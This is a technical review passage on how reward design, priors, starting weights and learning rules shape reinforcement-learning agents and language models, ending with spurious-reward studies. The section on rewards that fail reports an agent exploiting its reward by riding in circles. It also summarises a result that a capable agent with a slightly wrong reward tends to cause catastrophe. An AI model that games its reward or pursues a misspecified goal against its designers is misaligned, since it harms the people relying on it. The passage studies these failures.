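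### Rewards that dictate behaviour

Sorg himself gives an example of a reward that can't adapt. For any policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state, let

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A planner that looks at least one step ahead will follow $\pi$ whatever its model predicts. If $\pi$ goes through the door, this reward penalises every step of the detour, so the agent will keep walking into the locked door however much it learns. The designer would have done better to store the same policy in the starting parameters and reward the agent for food, because experience would then have overwritten the policy.

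The other extreme is a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Any policy could be optimal under this reward in some world, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on what it learns about its world. Most useful rewards lie between the two extremes. For example, a small bonus for being near water lets the agent choose its route but builds in the designer's assumption that food is near water.

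A designer can't always choose the most adaptable reward, because a weak agent may make no progress with it. Sorg observes that less limited agents do better with rewards close to the pure goal. A limited agent needs a reward that specifies more of its behaviour, which makes the reward more likely to become wrong when the world changes.

### Learned rewards against learned policies

Zheng and colleagues compared the channels directly. They trained a neural network to produce rewards, and used those rewards to train agents that started each lifetime with random weights. After simulating part of a lifetime, they calculated how a small change to the reward network would have affected the agent's learning and, as a result, its score on the designer's objective. They then adjusted the network to raise that score. Only the reward network carried over from one lifetime to the next.

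One of their grid worlds has three objects. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The values stay fixed for a lifetime of many short episodes. The learned reward led new agents to A and C in the first few episodes, and then to whichever had turned out better. It discouraged visits to B throughout. The reward network could do this because it received the whole history of the lifetime, while the agent's policy received only the current state. When the researchers limited the network to the current step, performance fell sharply.

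The learned reward could even prepare an agent for a change. In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward turned negative for the object the agent currently preferred. This made the agent's choices more random, and it recovered faster after the swap than agents with ordinary rewards. But this knowledge is specific to the timing of the swap. If the swap came after 400 episodes instead, the same reward would push the agent away from the best object far too early.

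Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that store knowledge in the agent itself. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) finds starting weights that a few steps of training can adapt to any task in a family. RL² trains a network with a memory to maximise its total score over a whole lifetime, and the network adapts by using its memory of what has happened.

When the tasks stayed the same, RL² did best. MAML and RL² both performed well from the first episode because they had already learned to move around the grid. The agents with the learned reward began by acting at random, but they eventually overtook MAML and reached about the same level as RL².

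The no-gain proof implies that a learned reward shouldn't beat a perfectly trained RL² network, because that network would act like a Bayes-optimal agent with the right prior.

The researchers then changed the agent in three ways. They reversed the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. They added four diagonal moves. They also switched the learning algorithm to Q-learning, having trained the reward with an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a separate estimate of how well the policy is doing. The learned reward was still useful in all three cases. MAML and RL² did poorly with reversed actions, and Zheng and colleagues saw no clear way to apply them to the other two changes.

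Reversing the actions is a weaker test than it looks. An agent with random weights hasn't yet learned what "left" does, so the reversal gives it essentially the same learning problem as before. The reward also depends on where the agent goes, not on which action took it there. RL², in contrast, was never trained on worlds with reversed actions, and in effect gave them no probability. Training it on both kinds of world might have removed the problem. The diagonal moves and the change of algorithm are better evidence that a reward can work for agents other than the one it was made for.

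### Starting weights as a prior

MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ that work well after a little training. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\sum_j L_j^{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_j^{\text{seen}}(\theta)\big).$$

$L_j^{\text{seen}}$ is the error on a few examples from task $j$, and $L_j^{\text{new}}$ is the error on other examples from the same task. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step of size $\alpha$. MAML therefore optimizes the starting weights for low error after that step, and they may perform poorly before it.

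Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that these starting weights act as a prior. In linear regression with squared error, a few training steps from $\theta$ give exactly the most probable weights given the data and a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. The width of that prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the training inputs.

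With a single weight, the result is easy to check. Let $\phi^*$ be the value that fits the task's data best, and suppose each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps the weight is

$$\phi_k = 0.8^k\,\theta + (1 - 0.8^k)\,\phi^*.$$

After three steps, the starting value still has 51% of the influence, the same share a Bayesian would give it if the prior were about as informative as the data. After 20 steps on the same data, its share is only about 1%.

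Starting weights, unlike an ordinary prior, lose influence with every training step, even if the data stay the same. A Bayesian who looks at the same ten examples again learns nothing new, so the prior keeps its influence until more data arrive. A designer who wants starting weights to act as a prior therefore also has to limit the training.

For nonlinear networks, Grant and colleagues find only a looser correspondence, with a prior that nobody has written down. The starting weights also give the centre of a prior but not how confident the agent should be in it. In the ten-pull problem, a starting estimate of 0.4 for the second arm could describe an arm that pays four times in ten or one that either always pays or never does. The difference matters because a single pull reveals what every later pull will pay only in the second case.

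### Carrying a reward from task to task

An agent may also keep its body and its planner but receive a new objective. Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013) studied this case in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, using a maze like the one with the worms. They added a shelter, which breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent returns. In each task, the designer chooses a reward for eating and a penalty for each step with a broken shelter, both between 0 and 1.

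The agent knows the maze perfectly but looks only two steps ahead. A bonus for places it hasn't visited recently helps when food matters most, but a penalty helps when the shelter matters most, because it keeps the agent at home. The best weight on the bonus ranged from −1 (a penalty) to 0.9, depending on the task.

Guo and colleagues compared four agents:

| Agent | Reward at the start of a new task |
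|---|---|
| Conventional | The new objective, which the agent never adjusts |
| No transfer | The new objective, which the agent then adjusts |
| Sequential transfer | The adjusted reward from the last task |
| Reward mapping | The reward that the agent predicts will suit the new objective |

The reward mapping agent learns from its earlier tasks which adjusted reward went with which objective. It scored highest whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average, and the conventional agent scored lowest. Its lead over the agent without transfer shrank as tasks got longer, because that agent had more time to find a good reward. The reward mapping agent also stayed ahead when the researchers counted its extra computing time.

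Sequential transfer helped when tasks were short, but at 500 steps it did worse than starting afresh. The longer a task lasted, the more closely the agent fitted its reward to that task, and the more it had to undo when the next task required something different. A rule for choosing rewards did carry over reliably, though it was still rough after 50 tasks. It had the right general pattern, but its weights ran only from −0.30 to 0.47.

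A second experiment also changed the environment. Each computer in a network chose where to send packets of data, and tasks differed in the objective, in the likely destinations of the packets, or in both. The reward mapping agent again did best in all three cases. A rival method, which kept a library of old policies and reused the most suitable one, was designed for tasks that differ only in the objective, and it came second on those.

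Guo and colleagues conclude that rewards can transfer across changes in the environment because they specify what to do and not how. This experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. Its rewards had a separate adjustable number for every combination of packet destination and next computer, enough to produce any routing policy, so they could specify how to act. The agent also received a description of the new traffic and used it to choose its reward. The agent it was compared with differed in both its learning method and what it stored. The researchers didn't try giving their planner a starting policy or starting values, which would have required substantial changes to it.

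A learned reward can also mix the goal with facts about the map it was learned on. *DrS* (2024) tests one in a world of rooms connected by gates. The reward function's input is only the 3-by-3 area around the agent. It rewards moving up, because the goal is in the top room, and going through any gate in that area. On a new map, agents with this reward learned to complete the task perfectly, while those rewarded only for success did poorly. But the goal was still in the top room. If it had moved to the bottom, the reward for moving up would have led agents away from it.

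In the opposite arrangement, the agent keeps its knowledge of the world while the reward changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes forward-backward representations, which learn the structure of an environment before any reward exists. Given a few examples of a new reward, they can produce a nearly optimal policy for it, within the limits of the approximation. Tests of these methods hold the environment's dynamics fixed. Nobody has shown that they still work when the dynamics and the reward both keep changing.

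### Creatures that inherit skills and goals

Animals can inherit both kinds of knowledge. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built a simulated world with plants to eat, trees to hide in, and carnivores. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the creature's moves, and learning changed its inherited weights. The evaluation network scored how good a situation was and stayed fixed for life. If a move led to a situation with a higher score, the creature became more likely to repeat it. The inherited action weights are what this report calls starting parameters, and the evaluation network supplies the reward.

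Populations that could both learn and evolve survived better than those that could do only one. In the population that Ackley and Littman followed longest, inherited evaluations mattered most at first, because each generation used them to learn useful behaviour that no creature was born with. Later, creatures were born with much of that behaviour, and the inherited action weights mattered more.

Creatures born able to avoid carnivores no longer had to learn this skill, so selection stopped removing bad evaluations of carnivores. A population can go on for generations with a reward that would teach the wrong lesson. If the carnivores changed and the inborn skill stopped working, the creatures would have to learn to avoid them from that faulty reward.

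Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluation in this experiment was fairly easy to evolve because the network received the creature's health and energy directly. They tried 16-state worlds in which the agents weren't told which features affected their fitness. In some of these worlds, agents evolved quite accurate evaluations, and behaviour that early generations had to learn became increasingly inborn. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often made learning easier. In other worlds this didn't happen, and the outcome depended on details of the world and the agents.

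A recent replication makes the original finding look less secure. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world because the original report had left out many settings and given no statistical tests. They ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps, and also tried policies made of short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps a population survived.

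| | Neural network | List of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Learning and evolution together still did best within each column. But neural networks that only evolved did worse than both networks with fixed random weights (905) and creatures that moved at random (864). A trial of 2,000 steps may be too short for evolution to do much. A creature with full energy can make about 330 moves before it starves, so a trial covers only about six times that span.

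The structure of the policy made more difference than inheritance. Rule lists that learned but inherited nothing outlived neural networks that learned and inherited. Creatures inherit both their evaluations and their starting weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two, so it can't show how much each contributes to the benefit of evolution.

Designers can also have a computer discover the learning rule itself. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this by training a population of agents in many complex environments and improving the rule that updated them. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. A learning rule is thus another place to put knowledge, besides the reward, prior, starting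 parameters and model structure. It can carry over widely because it concerns how to learn from experience in general, but for the same reason it can't include specifics such as where the food is likely to be.

### Rewards that fail outside their first setting

These results favour rewards when somebody has checked that the reward still fits, but designers often don't check, or check with only one agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the usual practice, in which an expert writes a reward, trains an agent, looks at the result and tries again. In Singh and colleagues' hunger and thirst world, they found that a reward that works well with one learning algorithm can work badly with another, or with the same algorithm under different settings. They also watched experts design rewards, and saw them overfit the rewards in the same way.

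This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, whose reward still worked after a change of algorithm. But they tested only one such change, and they had trained their reward on many random agents over many lifetimes, whereas the experts adjusted theirs by hand to the agent they were using.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to score each situation by how good it looks, forgetting that the agent will add up the scores. Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 when it isn't hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but whether the agent eats depends on how far the food is from the water. On an open grid with the two five moves apart, the agent averages about 0.53 a step by going back and forth between them and 0.45 by staying at the water, so it goes and eats. If they are ten moves apart, going back and forth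 averages only about 0.39, so the agent stays at the water and never eats. A designer who tested the reward only on the first map would have no warning of this failure.

Rewards for self-driving cars have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to rewards from published research and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is to work out how much crash risk a reward makes acceptable. If a completed trip is worth 1, a crash −9 and staying parked 0, the agent should set out whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%, which allows more risk than most people would accept.

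An agent with a flawed reward often gets worse by the designer's measure as it gets better at learning. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent earned its bonus by riding in circles, and a more skilful agent would have circled more efficiently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a much stronger result for agents that pursue a fixed reward for outcomes, in a world where most outcomes an agent could bring about are far worse than the present one. A sufficiently capable agent with a slightly wrong reward tends to cause a catastrophe there, and the designer would have to convey an enormous amount of information about her preferences to prevent it.

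The paper contrasts a robot with random network weights, which falls over and lies there, with an extremely capable robot that pursues a random reward and rearranges the world to suit it. Bad starting weights make an agent incompetent, which is usually harmless, but a bad reward directs its competence at the wrong thing. The result depends on almost all reachable outcomes being terrible, which is more plausible for an agent that runs an energy grid than for one on a 6-by-6 grid. The result also doesn't cover rewards for actions themselves, such as Sorg's reward for following a fixed policy. Such a reward keeps the agent from finding disastrous shortcuts, but also from finding a way around a locked door.

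One remedy is to keep adjusting the reward as the agent changes, as in Devidze's method. But in that method, the expert who adjusts the reward already knows the best policy and the value of every state, and few designers do.

### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that an agent shouldn't take its reward literally. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well on the terrain she has in mind, which has no lava. When the robot later comes to lava, the reward gives no penalty for it, so a robot that maximises the reward drives straight in.

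Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of. Let each possible true objective be a list of weights $w$, with one weight for each feature of a path, such as the number of grass squares. The robot calculates

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

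Here $\tilde w$ is the reward Alice wrote and $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind. $\tilde\phi$ gives the average feature counts if the robot follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior over what she might want, and $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for how well her other possible rewards would have done.

Alice's environment had no lava, so the count for lava is zero under any reward, and the weight on lava drops out of the fraction. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward, but it learns a good deal about grass, because a different weight on grass would have led to different behaviour in that environment.

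Uncertainty alone isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and crossing it would save 0.4 in travel. The crossing is worth 0.4 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would still go in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot averse to risk. If it plans for the worst case, the crossing is worth −0.6 and it goes around. In their tests, this approach did much better than taking the reward literally, even when the designer hadn't given the robot a way to recognise lava. The same caution would also keep the robot off a new kind of surface that was safe.

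This method moves the designer's knowledge from the reward back into a prior. The robot now has beliefs about its objective, which further evidence from Alice could change. But the method requires the robot to know which environments Alice had in mind and to have a prior that includes something close to what she really wants.

The robot must also know what kind of agent the designer wrote the reward for. Sorg's best reward for short lifetimes penalised fish, although the designer valued fish far more than worms. If the robot assumed this reward was meant for a perfect planner, it would conclude that the designer preferred worms. It could then keep eating worms even when it had plenty of time to learn to fish. The formula can allow for a weak agent only if someone describes that agent's weaknesses correctly.

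### Which mistakes experience can correct

A version of the arm problem lets us compare all four channels after a change. The second arm pays 1 on each of its first 100 pulls and then breaks permanently. The agent knows that the safe arm still pays 0.5. We compare how many pulls that pay nothing the agent makes before it leaves the broken arm.

| Built-in knowledge | Empty pulls before the agent leaves |
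|---|---|
| Prior: the arm always pays unless it has broken for good | 1 |
| Starting estimate of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 | 7 |
| Model class: the arm pays at random, at a fixed rate | 101 |
| Reward: a bonus of 0.6 for every pull of the second arm | It never leaves |

The prior does best here because it describes the change that happens. Its probability for that change doesn't have to be right. Even if the agent gave the arm a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, a single empty pull would convince it, because nothing else could explain the result. Only a prior that gave a break zero probability would fail, and that amounts to a mistake in the model class.

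The agent that believes in a fixed rate updates its beliefs correctly after each pull, but it treats the 100 payouts it has seen as just as relevant after the break as before. (The figure of 101 assumes that it started out thinking all rates equally likely.) The more payouts it saw before the break, the longer it takes to notice the change, so after 1,000 payouts it would need about 1,000 empty pulls. The simple learner has no concept of a broken arm, but it does much better because it gradually forgets old payouts.

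An agent with the wrong model class doesn't always recover even this slowly. The bird in the dark room, for example, could never learn to predict which side it would come out on. Experience can make such an agent more confident without making it more accurate.

The bonus of 0.6 does permanent damage because it exceeds the safe arm's reward. A bonus of 0.2 would only delay a simple learner, which would leave the bonus arm after 12 empty pulls instead of 7. The agent doesn't find out that the bonus is misplaced in either case. People are in a similar position, since their desires evolved before contraception and knowing how it works doesn't change what they enjoy. Potential-based bonuses are an exception because their influence fades.

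A designer who isn't sure her advice will stay true can let the bonus expire. If the bonus applied only to the first 50 pulls, the simple learner would leave the broken arm after 7 empty pulls, as it would with no bonus.

Expiry is a disadvantage if the world changes in the other direction. Suppose the second arm is empty at first, the agent stops pulling it, and later someone repairs it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never discover the repair, whether or not its starting estimates were right. A Q-learner that acts at random one time in ten picks the second arm about once in 20 pulls. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven payouts from that arm to prefer it, which takes about 140 pulls. A planner whose prior includes repairs would check the arm again once the chance of a repair was high enough to justify a pull. A lasting bonus for actions the agent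 hasn't taken recently would also make it return to the arm, and the designer wouldn't need to know how often anyone repairs it.

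## Pretrained language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than any agent described so far. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Both steps set the model's starting parameters for reinforcement learning. The model then writes answers, a program or a second model rewards each one with a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

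A designer who knows that good mathematicians check their work could use that knowledge at either stage, by training the model on text in which people check their work or by adding a reward for checking. Under one common form of training, the two methods have exactly the same effect in theory, but their effects often differ in practice.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Take a single question. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability that the trained model gives it, and $r(x)$ its reward. Training then tries to maximise

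$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero if they agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best model multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of reward over penalty strength, then rescales:

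$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms, which gives $r(x) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute this into $J$. The starting probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}.$$

The first term is fixed. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps.

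Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the starting model is right 1% of the time. The best model is then right only 2.7% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, but 99.6% of the time with a strength of 0.1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. This prior is over answers rather than environments. The influence of starting parameters usually fades during training, but this prior's influence does not, because $\pi_0$ stays in the formula.

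Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues list cases from translation, summarisation and storytelling in which training without the penalty made a model's text less fluent and less varied. They conclude that the penalty explains the method's success better than the reward does. That is plausible for a model that writes stories, since its stories should vary, but less so for one that solves maths problems, since it needs only one right answer. Several recent methods for training models to solve maths problems drop the penalty.

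### Replacing one starting model with another

Suppose the designer has the starting model $\pi_0$ but would prefer to start from $\pi_1$. She can keep $\pi_0$, keep the penalty for leaving it, and change the reward to

$$r'(x) = r(x) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Then $\pi_0(x)\, e^{r'(x)/\beta} = \pi_1(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so the best model is the one the designer would have got by starting from $\pi_1$. The reweighting that corrects a wrong prior multiplies rewards by a ratio of probabilities, whereas here the designer adds $\beta$ times the logarithm of such a ratio to the reward.

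For example, suppose one answer has a starting probability of 1%, and she wants it to start at 20%, with the other answers keeping their relative proportions. With a penalty strength of 1, she adds

$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.01} \approx +3.0 \quad\text{to that answer, and}\quad \ln\frac{0.80}{0.99} \approx -0.21 \quad\text{to all the others.}$$

Only the difference matters, so a bonus of 3.21 on the one answer would work equally well. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a bonus of 0.32 is enough.

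Like the reweighting, the exchange fails if the starting model gives an answer zero probability. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but they give most texts a probability so small that it is effectively zero.

### Answers that never come up

Training doesn't calculate $\pi^*$ directly because it can only score answers that the model writes. A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

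An answer with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in 64 samples with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

An answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 15,600 batches of 64 answers, while one with a probability of 20% appears in practically every batch. In theory, a large enough bonus would make either answer the model's most likely one. But the model receives the bonus only after it writes the answer, so training could end before the rarer answer is ever rewarded.

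The starting model and the reward are therefore interchangeable at the optimum but not during training. The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because it treats each question in isolation. The model uses the same weights for every question, so training on easier questions can make a rare answer to a harder one more likely. The designer can also reward steps towards the answer, which the model produces more often than the full answer.

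### Giving the starting model more attempts

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing answers more likely, the starting model should find the same answers given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

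The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. The pattern was similar for programming and for maths problems with pictures. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

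An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model solves the first on 40% of attempts and the second on 2%, for an average of 21%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, for an average of 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

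Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The starting model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23.

The loss of solvable problems must come from training rather than from the reward itself, because the formula for $\pi^*$ raises the probability of correct answers to every question that the starting model can answer at all. Training uses only a few samples per question and changes weights that all questions share. Adding a penalty of strength 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts than it did without the penalty. At that strength, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds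 by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty could hardly have preserved the starting model's variety, though this doesn't explain why the result was worse than with no penalty.

Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. The researchers tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It beat the original however many attempts each was given. The smaller model could learn from the stronger one's solutions to reach answers it would hardly ever have sampled on its own.

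### Problems just beyond the model's reach

The limit that Yue and colleagues found doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. ProRL, a project that trained models for longer, reported large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that the starting models did badly on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can also take a model beyond its starting ability. The question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data they were pretrained on.

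Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

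On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Practice on harder problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could sometimes solve, raised the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42% and also helped on problems with 15 to 20. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard. This fits the sampling limit, since a model gets no reward from a problem it never solves.

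A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The researchers wrote the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. They pretrained models on easy and hard problems in the first setting but only on two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't transfer the model's skill to it. With 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations.

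The researchers also compared the two channels, giving each the same amount of computation. They used problems with 11 to 14 operations either as worked solutions for the model to predict, a stage called mid-training, or as questions for reinforcement learning. On problems of the same difficulty, the model did better when all or four-fifths of the computation went to worked solutions. Problems with 15 to 20 operations, the hardest, favored spending most of the computation on reinforcement learning, but not all. A mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these problems.

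Models learn familiar problems faster from the worked solutions than from the rewards, which isn't surprising because the solutions contain more information. Zhang and colleagues describe mid-training as a way to install what the model needs before it explores. They also found that a reward based 80% on correct steps and 20% on the final answer improved first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4 to 5%. The study used only tiny models and one kind of puzzle, so these percentages are unlikely to hold for large models, but large models should still need some initial success.

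### Habits a model has to start with

Two models with similar scores can improve by very different amounts when trained with the same reward. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

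Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen.

In control experiments, Llama did no better than before (about 30 to 35%) when the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length. But when every example reached a wrong answer, it did as well as with correct examples, as long as the reasoning showed the right habits. Llama evidently learned how to search from the examples, and could then learn from the reward which searches succeed.

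A model can learn these habits outside the game. Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, rewritten to include checking and backtracking. Llama then learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. Similar pages without these habits helped little.

They didn't try giving Llama a bonus for backtracking, the obvious alternative. A related experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a bonus can make a useful habit more frequent but can't easily create one. It rewarded models only for including the word "python" in their answers, whether or not the answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often wrote code to help it reason, did so in over 99% of its answers within 20 training steps, and its accuracy rose. Models from other families, which couldn't use code well, improved little.

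### Random rewards

The most surprising results in *Spurious Rewards* came from rewards that contained no useful information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | +27.1 |
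| A wrong answer that the starting model gave most often | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss gave Qwen nearly three quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. Random rewards nearly always failed with Llama and OLMo models, and often made them worse. So the useful knowledge must have been in Qwen's starting weights.

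Part of it was the habit of writing code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

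The designer can also use the reward to discourage a model's bad habits. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers. It was right in 21% of the answers with code and 40% of those without. Rewarding the model for the right format made it worse, but withholding that reward from any answer that contained code raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. Like Sorg's rewards for short-sighted birds, this reward suits a particular agent's weakness and would harm an agent that lacks that weakness.

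Random rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average, because GRPO compares each answer with others in its group, and a random reward is as likely to favour a bad answer as a good one. Shao and colleagues now attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. They derive that this limit produces a net push towards whatever the model already does often when rewards are random. When they switched clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably but drifted up or down by chance in individual runs.

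Other researchers attribute these results to memorisation of the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the trained model's internals and reports further signs that it was recalling memorised problems. Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this explanation. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

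The starting score of 49.4% may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few examples added to its prompt, since adding them requires no training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text can improve its score considerably. A better prompt could therefore have produced some of the apparent gain from random rewards.

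*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the evidence on random rewards as conflicting, since in some experiments they didn't help consistently and even did harm.

### One lucky run in sixteen

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) challenges both the memorisation account and the idea that only Qwen benefits. The team took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development, trained them further, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorised. Early versions barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Versions from late in pretraining improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. With versions saved after the start of mid-training, which used more carefully chosen data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

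A model's starting score didn't show how much it could improve. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when trained with the same correct rewards.

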